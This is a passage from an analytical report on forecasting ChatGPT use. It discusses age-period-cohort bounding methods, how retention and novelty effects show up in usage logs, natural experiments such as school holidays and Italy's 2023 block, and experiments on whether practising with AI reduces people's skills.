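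Fosse and Winship then added an assumption based on the crack cocaine epidemic, which many researchers believe raised violent crime. They assumed only that the period effect did not fall continuously from the early 1980s to the early 1990s. This narrowed the cohort range to between −1.46 and −0.72, so if both assumptions are correct, later cohorts were less prone to homicide.

Nothing comparable is available yet for ChatGPT, because products and publicity have changed every year since 2023. If they hardly changed for a year or two, any change in a cohort's use during that time would come from aging or fading novelty, and a forecaster could use it to set limits on the age slope.

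In their review of age-period-cohort methods, Fosse and Winship also analysed vocabulary, for which the intrinsic estimator gave opposite cohort trends under different codings. Their sample was 23,824 white American men aged 30 or over. They assumed that, overall, vocabulary does not shrink with age. Under that assumption, the cohort slope had to be at least 0.51 on their scale, meaning that later-born men knew more words.

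The assumption about age could not provide an upper limit, so they estimated how much of the cohort trend might come from rising education, which gave a slope of 0.89. They argued that the true slope should be no higher than this, because more television and less newspaper reading had probably held vocabulary back. This put the cohort slope between 0.51 and 0.89.

*A Bounding Approach to Age–Period–Cohort Analysis* examines worry about crime between 1994 and 2020, using more than 544,000 yearly responses from the German Socio-Economic Panel. The researchers identified a declining period trend by assuming that worry is unlikely to decrease between late adolescence and adulthood, but they noted that narrowing the age and cohort effects might require further assumptions. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Rohrer applies bounding analysis to attitudes towards working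 mothers in the German General Social Survey. She considers the method particularly open about its assumptions.

### Do the limits only restate the analyst's beliefs?

A sceptic could object that bounding analysis restates the analyst's assumptions. Someone who assumes that later-born people are no less inclined to use AI will find a cohort slope of zero or more. Fosse and Winship accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that the available data can't verify the assumptions and that a mistaken theory can lead to mistaken limits.

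For ChatGPT, the objection applies fully to two of the six limits, the top of the age range and the bottom of the cohort range, because these limits are simply the assumptions. The other four combine an assumption with survey results. A forecaster might believe that aging doesn't raise AI use without realizing that the period slope must then be at least 7.6 points a year.

Gowen and colleagues suggest starting with assumptions about effects other than the one of main interest. They did this in a study of the pay gap between American men and women, using survey records of nearly two million full-time workers from 1975 to 2018. They assumed that:

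- the effect of age widens the pay gap between 25 and 34, when many women have children;
- the effect of age does not widen it continuously between 35 and 49;
- changing conditions have, on the whole, favoured women's pay.

Together, these assumptions imply that women's pay relative to men's rose by about 5.5 to 9 percent with each later decade of birth, even though none of them concerns cohorts. Also assuming that the cohort slope was positive did not change the result.

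The data can also contradict a set of assumptions. Gowen and colleagues tried replacing their third assumption with a stronger one, that conditions became more favourable to women with each five-year period. On their scale, this required a period slope above 0.035, but the two assumptions about age allowed no more than 0.029. No set of slopes satisfied all three assumptions, so at least one must be wrong, although the data could not show which.

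Forecasts of AI use can also rest on assumptions that conflict with the data. Suppose a forecaster assumes that aging does not lower ChatGPT use and that each birth year adds at most 0.5 points. Under those assumptions, the gap can be no more than 0.5 points per year of age, but the surveys show a gap of nearly 0.8.

Methods that give a single answer also rely on assumptions, usually stronger ones. The advantage of bounding analysis is that readers can replace an assumption they doubt and recalculate the limits. The midpoint of a range is not necessarily the best estimate, though Fosse and Winship's graphs mark it with a dashed line, which could encourage readers to treat it as one. For ChatGPT, the midpoint of the cohort range is 0.4, close to the intrinsic estimator's 0.37, but the surveys give no reason to prefer either value. A forecaster who considers some parts of the range more likely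 than others needs further evidence, which could be stated as a Bayesian prior.

### Unequal age bands and the 100 percent ceiling

A standard model may produce a single answer from Pew's unequal age bands even though the identification problem remains. This can happen because, when age, period and cohort groups have different widths, birth year no longer exactly equals survey year minus age in the grouped data. Gowen and colleagues warn that unequal groups impose hidden assumptions that some effects are equal, and that changing the boundaries can greatly change the results. Fosse and Winship add that unequal intervals can create false cycles in the estimates. The limits for ChatGPT avoid both problems by using only average slopes, so they can't show effects confined to a few ages or birth years.

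The limits in percentage points also can't hold as use approaches 100 percent. Repeating the analysis with the log odds of use avoids this problem. Under the original two assumptions, the period slope is between about 0.44 and 0.48 a year, and the cohort slope is between 0 and 0.046 per birth year. Period still accounts for at least 90 percent of the rise on this scale, and cohort for anything from none to all of the age gap.

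At the top of the cohort range, people born 40 years later have about six times the odds of using ChatGPT at the same age and under the same conditions. If half of the earlier cohort used it, about 86 percent of the later one would. But if 90 percent of the earlier cohort used it, about 98 percent of the later one would, a difference of only 8 points. If nearly everyone comes to use ChatGPT, uncertainty about cohorts would therefore matter little for a forecast of whether people ever use it. It would matter much more for less common behaviour, such as acting on a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, if the cohort differences were similarly large.

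## Testing whether use fades as novelty wears off

A forecaster could narrow the range for the cohort effect by finding out how people's use of AI changes as they age. But AI users followed for a few years are also getting used to a new product. The novelty effect, the extra use that comes from a product being new to someone, depends on how long ago they started using it, regardless of their age or the year.

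Time since starting affects the age gap because young people started earlier. In Pew's surveys, 33 percent of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT by July 2023, and 61 percent used it in February 2026. If few of those early users have quit, about half of today's young users have more than two and a half years' experience. The figures for people aged 65 and over were 4 and 19 percent, so at most about a fifth of older users have that much experience. If use fades with experience, novelty is inflating older people's use more than young people's, and the lasting age gap is larger than the current one. If people use AI more as they learn what it can do, part of the current gap exists only because young people started earlier.

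### Time since starting as a further clock

Time since starting has its own identification problem:

time since starting = today's date − start date

Let ν be the change in a person's weekly messages with each year since they started, π the change with each calendar year as products improve, and δ the difference between people who start one year and those who start the year before. Then:

messages = constant + ν × years since starting + π × date + δ × start date

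Suppose a company's logs show that people who signed up together send 2 more messages a week with each passing year, so ν + π = 2. Suppose also that each year's newcomers send 1 message a week fewer than the previous year's newcomers did at the same stage, so π + δ = −1. All three of these readings fit:

| Reading | ν (experience) | π (date) | δ (start date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience makes no difference | 0 | 2 | −3 |
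| Novelty fades while the product improves | −3 | 5 | −6 |
| People learn, and the product's changes don't matter | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Growing use within a sign-up group doesn't rule out a novelty effect, because improvements to the product can hide it. Users also get older as they gain experience, though over a year or two aging probably matters much less.

Novelty should still be easier to detect than a cohort effect, because it should fade quickly at first and then level off, and data can identify such a bend. If novelty matters, use should drop at the same point after sign-up, perhaps in the second month, among people who started in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A new model or feature should instead raise use on the same date in every group. Only a slow, steady decline over several years would go undetected.

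Researchers could identify the slope too if they randomized start dates. They might give half of a group access to a product now and the other half access in six months. The two halves would be equally inclined to use it, so δ would be zero, and any difference between them on a given day would come from experience. Participants would have to be free to stop using the product, though few would be new to AI in general.

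### Who counts in a retention figure

Most companies look for fading use by measuring retention, the share of a starting group that is still active later. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) measures retention for a tool that hospital staff use to search patient records. The researchers group people by the month they first used the tool, then calculate what share of each group used it in each later month. People who skip a month count as active again when they return, and people who never return stay in the denominator.

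Many published figures leave out people who quit. Suppose 100 people sign up for a chatbot. Half send one message a day and half send five. A year later, all the light users have quit and the heavy users still send five messages a day.

| Measure | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per active user | 3 | 5 |
| Messages per person who signed up | 3 | 2.5 |
| Share still active | 100% | 50% |

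Messages per active user rise by two-thirds, although no individual user sends more than before. A forecaster who saw only that row would conclude that people rely on chatbots more as they gain experience.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) follows organisations from the week they adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to employers, and records weeks without use as zero. But an organisation that gives up entirely and closes its workspace drops out of the data instead of counting as zero.

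Definitions of staying also differ. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) counts an account as retained in week 5 if it uses the same AI model in week 5 or any later week through week 12. Someone who used the model only in weeks 1 and 11 would therefore count as retained in weeks 2 through 10, when a week-by-week count would mark them absent. In the same analysis, experienced users stayed with a model longer than inexperienced ones. The people quickest to give up may have left before they could become experienced, which could explain why this looks like the opposite of a novelty effect.

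People can also leave one AI product without giving up AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, which gives users access to many companies' models, found that most groups of new users abandoned a given model quickly. Many of those who left may have switched to another model. Some groups that had tried models from the Chinese company DeepSeek returned to them two or three months later. In Slovenia, the share of internet users who used generative AI rose from 51 percent in 2025 to 80 percent in 2026, while the share of weekly AI users who used ChatGPT fell from 83 to 69 percent, according to the Center for Social Informatics (2026) at the University of Ljubljana.

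Survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live, can also estimate the chance that someone still using a product will stop in the next interval. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) applied it to undergraduates' chat logs and found that students who received unintended or inconsistent answers quit at a rate 99 percent lower than other students (a hazard ratio of 0.01). Students who keep using ChatGPT have more time to run into its mistakes, which could explain much of this result, although one student did persist through 141 turns of errors.

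A single month of logs can't show whether use fades as novelty wears off. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel, 2026) covers 76,485 distance-learning students in Germany in February 2025. Of these, 44,035 used the university's AI assistant that month, including 2,509 who had never used it before. The other 32,450 may have stopped using it, never tried it, or been writing a thesis, for which it is generally not used.

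### ChatGPT's sign-up groups

The largest body of evidence comes from OpenAI's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks use of the consumer product from its launch in November 2022, grouping people by when they signed up. It presents the results in two importantly different ways.

One chart shows the total number of messages from each group, so people who quit count as zero. Messages from the earliest users, who had joined by March 2023, declined somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and by 2025 were higher than ever. The other chart shows messages per weekly active user, which leaves out anyone who sent nothing that week. Chatterji and colleagues report that this measure grew consistently within every group and was higher for people who signed up earlier.

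Total messages equal the number of active users multiplied by the messages each one sends on average. If messages per active user grew while the earliest group's total fell in 2023, the number of active users in that group must have fallen. That would mean some of the first people to try ChatGPT stopped or used it less often, as a novelty effect would predict, although the summer holidays and other causes could have contributed. The total later recovered, but this doesn't show how many people came back, because a minority of very heavy users could have raised it.

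The second chart is also poorly suited to detecting novelty wearing off. Each line begins 90 days after the sign-up quarter ends, and each point averages the previous 90 days. A three-week burst of enthusiasm would be over for most users before the line began.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth within groups to better models (π in the equation above) and to people gradually discovering new uses (ν). TechSpot, a technology news site, reads the chart as showing that established users' daily messages hardly changed for long periods, then rose after new features or upgrades. That timing gives some support to the explanation based on better models, because gradual discovery should produce a smoother rise.

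OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers the early weeks better. It reports that users sent 50 percent more messages six months after signing up than in their first 28 days, when novelty should be strongest. The data come from one in a thousand accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only people who joined before December could have been users for six months by then, so the figure depends on about six weeks of sign-ups. Their use could also have grown because ChatGPT improved over the winter.

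OpenAI left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, but its description leaves unclear whether people who quit later are counted as sending zero messages. Suppose 40 percent had quit. If they are counted, the remaining users must be sending two and a half times the group's original average. If they are not, and those who stayed began as average users, the group as a whole is sending 10 percent fewer messages than at the start. The same page reports that users had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried, but this is a running total, so it would not fall even if people used the product less.

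Weekly user counts also do not show whether use fades as novelty wears off, because they can keep growing while many people leave, provided enough others start or return. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*, an analyst's commentary, suggests that ChatGPT's retention is low and that many people drift in and out within a month, though this is conjecture.

### Copilot users and home computers

Change across all users can differ greatly from change in any one user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examined 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It excluded anyone who had used Copilot from January to March, so that most of the sample would be new users. Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 percent of requests from Copilot users as a whole, and more complex tasks became more common.

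Individual users' messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2 percent. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Without individual histories, an analyst would have mistaken the arrival of different users for learning by existing ones.

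New Copilot users increasingly resembled its heaviest users, but later ChatGPT users sent fewer messages than early ones. Forecasters therefore can't assume that late adopters are less committed, and comparisons of new users in 2023 and 2026 have to allow for differences in either direction.

Hicke and Tomlinson call people's habits "sticky", but their result is about how people use a chatbot while they keep using it. They deliberately selected about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group active on 50 or more. This gave them enough frequent users to study, but it means the sample can't show how many people gave up on Copilot, including those who left after trying it once.

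Browsing records from home computers cover people whether or not they use AI. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used such records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The share that had ever visited ChatGPT rose from 9.3 percent in late 2023 to 16.3 percent in late 2024. It rose from 14.1 to 24.1 percent among younger households and from 6.3 to 10.6 percent among older ones, so the gap widened from about 8 points to 13.5. These figures can't show whether use fades, because Blank and colleagues still counted households as users after they stopped, to avoid misclassifying people who had moved to a phone app or another chatbot.

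Browsing time is more informative. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14 to 0.40 percent over the same year. If adopters spend about as long online as other households, ChatGPT took up about 1.5 percent of adopting households' browsing time in late 2023 and 2.5 percent in late 2024. These figures divide ChatGPT's share of all browsing time by the share of households that had ever used it, so they include households that had quit, with their use counted as zero.

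Every adopter in late 2023 had started within the previous year or so. By late 2024, more than half of adopters had first used ChatGPT about a year or more earlier. If novelty had been the main reason for use, average use per adopter should have fallen as adopters gained experience, but it rose by over 60 percent. Improvements to ChatGPT in 2024 or heavier use by the newest adopters could have outweighed some fading. The data also omit phones and work computers. Even so, this average is better evidence against a large novelty effect than messages per active user, because it still includes people who quit.

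### A five-day trial of AI advice

Logs record what people do but not how much they trust the answers. In a trial, researchers can ask participants the same questions repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information from an initial survey, or one that had no personal information.

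With each session, participants found the model more useful and more competent, and felt closer to it. These increases were small, at 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations a day. Participants also reported being more willing to take the model's advice as the week went on, by about 0.08 standard deviations a day. The increases in usefulness, competence and closeness were similar in all three groups, so personalisation explains little of the change. Akbulut and colleagues attribute it to repeated exposure, but each day also brought a new topic, which may have contributed.

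The trial included a behavioural measure of over-reliance, which comes closer to deference. After the last session, participants suggested alternative uses for a household object with help from an AI system, some of whose ideas were impossible. The researchers led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, then counted how many impossible ideas they accepted. That number did not differ significantly between the three groups.

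Participants did this task only once, so the result can't show whether five days of use made them check advice more or less carefully. Giving the task to a random half on the first day and to the other half on the last would have tested this. The trial does suggest that people's stated willingness to take advice grows with early experience.

Five days is a short time for novelty to wear off. The researchers also offered participants $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing, so attendance shows little about who would have continued voluntarily. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 108 did not complete all five. The analysis excludes them and covers 992 of the 999 who did. If the people who left were the least impressed, the results overstate how much opinions improve with use.

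### Why use levelled off among young Americans

Pew found that ChatGPT use among under-30s rose by only 3 points in the year to February 2026, and Gallup found no significant change in weekly AI use among Generation Z. Young people may have reached saturation, with nearly everyone who wants to use AI already doing so. They may have become disillusioned, or the novelty may have worn off. These explanations make different predictions:

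| Explanation | Frequency among users | Quitting | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Steady or still rising | Low | Take up AI at about the same high rate |
| Disillusion | Falls among new and experienced users alike | Rises at about the same date for everyone | Fewer start |
| Fading novelty | High at first, then lower | Mostly soon after starting | Keep trying it, but many don't stay |

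The evidence on frequency of use favours saturation. Gallup's figure for weekly use did not fall, and OpenAI (2026) reports that messages from every age group increased in the first quarter of the year. OpenAI's figures are worldwide totals, so growth elsewhere could hide a decline among young Americans, but nothing in them suggests that young people are losing interest.

Young people's share of messages has fallen, but they may still be sending more messages than before. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 increased their share in almost every country over the past year, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Its figures cover only users who gave their age. Suppose younger users send 60 messages one year and 72 the next, while older users go from 40 to 60. The younger group's share falls from 60 to about 55 percent even though it sends a fifth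 more messages.

So far, disillusion with AI appears in what people say about it rather than in how much they use it. Gallup found that excitement among Generation Z fell sharply while use held up. Slovenian adults show the same combination on a larger scale. The Center for Social Informatics surveyed 1,435 people in May 2026 and found that trust in AI had fallen since 2025 among both new and existing users, so more sceptical late adopters can't fully explain the decline. People also reported that AI saved them less time in work and study than a year earlier. Yet use rose by 29 points, and 91 percent of students used AI for their education. People may keep using a tool they trust less because it still saves them time, or because their classmates and colleagues use it.

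The data on new entrants do not suggest disillusion either. Nearly three-quarters of American 13-year-olds in the 2026 Youth AI Safety Institute survey had already tried a chatbot, so the cohorts now approaching adulthood are not avoiding AI. But having tried one is compatible with both saturation and fading novelty. The rate at which young Americans quit would distinguish between the two, and none of these sources measures it.

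Pew's change of wording makes this gap more serious because it could have removed from the 2026 count, all at once, everyone who had quit since the launch. If it did, the apparent plateau in 2026 is partly the result of novelty wearing off in earlier years.

On balance, the data suggest that the number of young users is close to its ceiling, with no sign that those who remain are using AI less. They could still use it more, since fewer than half of the chatbot users under 30 in Pew's survey used one every day. Some early users probably stopped as the novelty faded, but the browsing data and the recovery among ChatGPT's first sign-ups make it unlikely that most current use depends on novelty.

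Pew could test this in its next survey by keeping the 2026 wording. If the change of wording caused the plateau, use among under-30s should start rising again. If use has reached saturation, it should stay near 61 percent, and if young people have become disillusioned, it should fall. Pew could also ask when people first used a chatbot and when they last did. Researchers could then count those who had quit and compare people of different ages with the same amount of experience.

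## Testing the causes behind each effect

As people get older they leave school, start jobs and retire, which affects what they need a chatbot for. Fosse and Winship treat age, period and cohort as stand-ins for causes like these, which researchers usually don't measure. Measuring them can make it possible to separate the three effects, because birth year and calendar year determine a person's age but not these causes. For example, two people born on the same day are always the same age, but one may be a student and the other a bricklayer.

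### Measuring what changes with age

Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, turned this observation into a method. The method uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "front-door criterion", which he illustrates with smoking. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but an unmeasured gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. Researchers can then measure how much tar smoking leaves, and how much the risk of cancer rises with tar among people who smoke the same amount. They can multiply the two results to get the effect of smoking without measuring the gene.

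In a model of AI use, age takes the place of smoking, and the changes that come with age take the place of tar. Suppose age affects ChatGPT use only through whether people are students and whether they have office jobs, with these invented figures:

| Cause | Change in its share per year of age | Effect on ChatGPT use | Contribution to the age slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a student | −1 point | +30 points | −0.3 |
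| Having an office job | −0.4 points | +25 points | −0.1 |

The age slope is then −0.4 points a year. Pew's surveys imply that the age and period slopes add up to 7.6 and that the cohort slope is 0.8 above the age slope. That makes the period slope 8.0 and the cohort slope 0.4, so half of the age gap would be a cohort effect.

A researcher can estimate the effect of being a student by comparing students with non-students born in the same year, within the same survey. Winship and Harding show that the researcher needs a complete list of causes for only one of age, period and cohort, and can put the other two into the model directly.

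Their example concerns political alienation among 1,705 married white American men, surveyed in six presidential election years between 1956 and 1980. The men counted as alienated if they agreed that public officials didn't care much what people like them thought. In the first model, period affected alienation only through employment, age only through church attendance, and cohort only through education. That model failed a test of fit, but a fuller one that included causes such as the Watergate scandal and the president's party passed.

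Winship and Harding then used the fuller model to compare men born in 1936–39 and surveyed in 1976 with men born in 1908–11 and surveyed in 1960. On the model's scale, the period effect on alienation was 0.89, the cohort effect was −0.16 and the age effect was close to zero. The cohort effect was negative mainly because the later-born men had more education. An earlier study had rejected a cohort effect because its authors knew of no reason for one.

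### When the list of causes is incomplete

The method depends on the list of causes being complete. Suppose aging also lowers ChatGPT use by 0.3 points a year because people's routines become more settled, and nobody has measured this. The true slopes are then −0.7 for age, 8.3 for period and 0.1 for cohort. The model's estimates will still be −0.4, 8.0 and 0.4, so 0.3 of the estimated 0.4 cohort slope is due to aging. A test of fit can detect a missing cause like this only if its effect is nonlinear in age.

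Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification*, used simulations to test how such errors distort results. They generated data on deaths from heart disease for 100,000 people, 1,000 times for each scenario. Period affected deaths through body mass, smoking, cholesterol-lowering drugs and a fourth cause representing everything researchers fail to measure. Leaving out causes biased the estimates of the age, period and cohort effects. Relative to its size, the cohort effect was the most biased, because it was the smallest. When omitted causes worked in opposite directions, their biases partly cancelled out.

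A second kind of error arises when a cause depends on more than one of the three variables. Being a student depends on age, but later-born people also tend to stay in education longer. The researcher then has to decide how much of the change in student numbers comes from age and how much from birth year, which is the original identification problem applied to the cause.

Confounding can also mislead. If curious people both study for longer and try more new technology, students will use ChatGPT more than others their age even if coursework makes no difference. In the simulations, an unmeasured confounder like this distorted the results more than leaving out the affected cause did.

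Bijlsma and colleagues advise applying the method to whichever of age, period and cohort has the weakest effect and the best-measured causes. For ChatGPT, that rules out period, which has a slope of about 8 points a year. A model that left out a tenth of the period effect would overstate both the age and cohort slopes by 0.8 points, the full width of the cohort range. Age is a better choice because surveys already cover study, work and family.

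They also doubt that researchers will often find a complete list of causes. Winship and Harding show that a partial list can still help set limits. If study and office work give an age slope of −0.4, and the forecaster assumes that any unmeasured effects of aging also lower use, the cohort slope can be no more than 0.4.

### Schoolwork and starting a job

Schoolwork is the most obvious cause of an age effect. In Gallup's 2026 survey of Generation Z, 56 percent of school pupils used AI at least weekly, compared with 48 percent of adults. Although both groups belong to one generation, the pupils were born later, so the difference could be a cohort effect rather than an effect of schoolwork. The adult figure also combines university students with people who have left education, so it may hide a larger difference between those who study and those who don't. Comparing 19-year-olds in education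 with 19-year-olds at work would be more informative.

Conditions at school are changing as well. The share of pupils who could reach AI tools on school computers rose from 36 to 49 percent in a year. In schools with an AI policy, the share of pupils allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55 to 65 percent. These changes reach only people of school age, so they could widen the age gap without any lasting difference between generations. Home matters too, since pupils whose parents often use AI are much more likely to use it often themselves.

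School holidays provide a better test because they remove schoolwork while students' birth years stay the same and their ages barely change. If students' AI use falls in June and recovers in September, a slow effect of aging or birth year cannot explain the change.

Several sources show this pattern, though none is conclusive:

- In August 2023, as American schools reopened, ChatGPT's web traffic rose very slightly in the United States while falling 3 percent worldwide, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes*. IBJ, an Indiana business newspaper, reported a rise of around 12 percent in a single week as the term began.
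- American searches for ChatGPT in Google's science category followed the 2024–25 academic calendar, as *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) found.
- The chat logs of 36 American undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* also followed the university calendar.
- On OpenRouter, use of OpenAI's models fell from 79.6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in May 2025 to 36.7 billion in June, according to the technology news site Futurism.

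The last figure is the most dramatic but also the least reliable. OpenRouter carries a small share of AI traffic, much of it from software developers, so a few large customers could shift its total. Use also dipped at weekends, as expected if much of it came from office workers. TechRadar reported a rebound in September, but by then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which produced 18.7 billion tokens on one day that month.

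Even a reliable figure for the holiday dip would not show how much use falls when people leave education for good, because many of them start jobs where they use AI. Suppose a student sends 20 messages a week in term, 8 of them for coursework, and 12 a week in the holidays. If she sends 18 a week in her first job, leaving university has lowered her use by only 2.

After graduation, using AI for work could well replace most of the use that came from schoolwork. Gallup cites an estimate that the share of American working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1 to 5.7 percent in 2025, and in Pew's survey employed people aged 30 to 49 were as likely as younger workers to use chatbots for work. The holiday dips show that schoolwork accounts for a good deal of young people's use, but they don't justify a forecast that use will fall sharply after graduation. A panel study that recorded the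 same people's use during term, in the holidays and in their first year of work would show fairly quickly whether it does.

### Capability, price and default settings

Bounding analysis has shown that conditions since 2023 account for nearly all of the recent rise in ChatGPT use. A forecast still depends on which conditions caused the rise, because some are easier to reverse than others. Companies can raise prices or switch off a default setting, but people are unlikely to lose access to better models once they exist.

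The best evidence comes from changes that reach many people on a date they did not choose. People may take up ChatGPT because their needs have changed, and those new needs would have altered their behaviour anyway. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) avoids this problem by using OpenAI's decision to open ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on 5 February 2025. American households that already used ChatGPT without an account gained the feature that day, whether or not their needs had changed. Researchers who knew the ages of household members could test whether the change raised use equally at all ages, as a strict period effect would.

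Releasing a new model to everyone on one day allows the same comparison for capability. The evidence so far is indirect, such as the rise in established users' messages after ChatGPT upgrades. To test price, a company could offer free subscriptions to randomly chosen users and record whether older people respond more than younger people. If cost keeps retired people away, their use should rise most.

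The age gap is smaller for AI summaries in search results than for chatbots, which suggests that default settings narrow it. The comparison is imperfect because reading a summary also takes less effort than starting a conversation.

Italy provided a shock in the opposite direction. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked the service there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians used tools to get around the block.

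A block comes close to measuring reliance, since it shows what people do when they have to handle a task another way. Users' cohorts and ages were effectively constant during Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023, so records of use by age could have shown who went without, who found a substitute and who evaded the block. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and few people can have come to depend on it. A similar interruption now would reveal more.

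### Habits formed in youth

The best evidence that early experience stays with people, as Mannheim argued, comes from politics. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin, 1989) used panel surveys of American voters from 1956 to 1980 to test whether people become steadily more resistant to change throughout life, or are open to change when young and then settle quickly. The results supported the second theory, with political attitudes least stable in late adolescence and early adulthood and much more stable afterwards. People over 65 gave less consistent answers, but Krosnick and Alwin traced this to random error rather than real changes of mind.

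In *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach used hundreds of thousands of survey responses to model each voter's preference as a running total of reactions to successive presidents. They estimated that events had the most influence at around age 18, about three times as much as at 40. Like Winship and Harding, they replaced the calendar year with a measured cause, in this case the president's popularity.

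Chatbot use differs from party support because people seldom have a practical reason to change parties but have one to change tools whenever a better one appears. Forecasters can still check the theory's prediction about AI. If the formative years run from 18 to 25, Americans born before about 1997 had already passed through them when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those born from about 2004 onwards will have spent all of those years with chatbots available. A cohort effect from growing up with AI should therefore rise across the birth years in between and then level off, unless better AI forms stronger habits.

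Growing up with AI does not explain most of today's age gap. In 2026, ChatGPT use was 36 points higher among people aged 30 to 49 than among those 65 and over, although almost nobody in either group had chatbots in their formative years. The gap between under-30s and people aged 30 to 49 was smaller in every survey, and growing up with AI can explain, at most, part of it. If there is a cohort effect among older people, it must have another cause, such as more schooling or earlier experience with computers.

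A forecaster who extends a cohort slope of 0.8 points per birth year to people born in 2026 assumes that each cohort will continue to rely on AI more than the one before it. The formative-years theory instead implies that reliance rises once across cohorts and then levels off.

### Does learning with AI leave people less able without it?

People can change a habit more easily than they can make up for a skill they never learned. If today's pupils let chatbots write their essays and solve their equations, they may depend on AI at 40 because they never learned to do that work themselves. Researchers have tested the first step in this argument, that people learn less when they practise with AI, by giving some people AI during practice and then testing everyone without it.

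*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in all. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes others by Shen and Tamkin, by Fan and colleagues, and by Contractor and Reyes. The table also includes a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), with figures reported in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026).

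| Experiment | Participants | Result without AI, compared with people who had practised without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school students learning maths over a semester | Exam scores 17 percent lower |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults solving fractions | Solved 57 percent of problems, against 74 percent |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults solving fractions | Solved 71 percent, against 77 percent |
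| Shen and Tamkin | Professional software engineers learning a new code library | Quiz scores 17 percent lower |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 people writing essays | No detectable difference in knowledge |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people in a supervised test | Scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |

Liu and colleagues' first result probably exaggerates the harm. They excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so they dropped 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the difference shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. Participants also had no reward for correct answers, so some may have stopped trying rather than become less able.

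The way people use AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. Contractor and Reyes also found that the gains went to people who asked for explanations, while those who had AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had AI. In the school experiment, a tutor designed to guide students rather than answer for them avoided most of the harm. Except in the tutor experiment, people chose how to use AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

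Not every experiment found harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people who had used AI did no worse afterwards, and those with less education did slightly better. Most of these tests took place within minutes or days of using AI, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

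Rismanchian and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning maths. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students solve by moving points on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. The decline disappeared in supervised assessments, so college students had not simply become faster.

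College students' knowledge appears to have suffered. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 70 percent of students used to get a question right, a drop of that size would leave about 64 percent. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 percent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, so a change in the curriculum is unlikely to explain the drop.

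By contrast, *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) found almost no effect. It used summer dips in ChatGPT use in 2023 and 2024 to identify parts of the United States where students relied heavily on it for schoolwork. Test scores in those places were no better or worse than elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, because a loss confined to one type of problem could disappear in an average across whole subjects and regions, and some students may have learned more with AI while others learned less.

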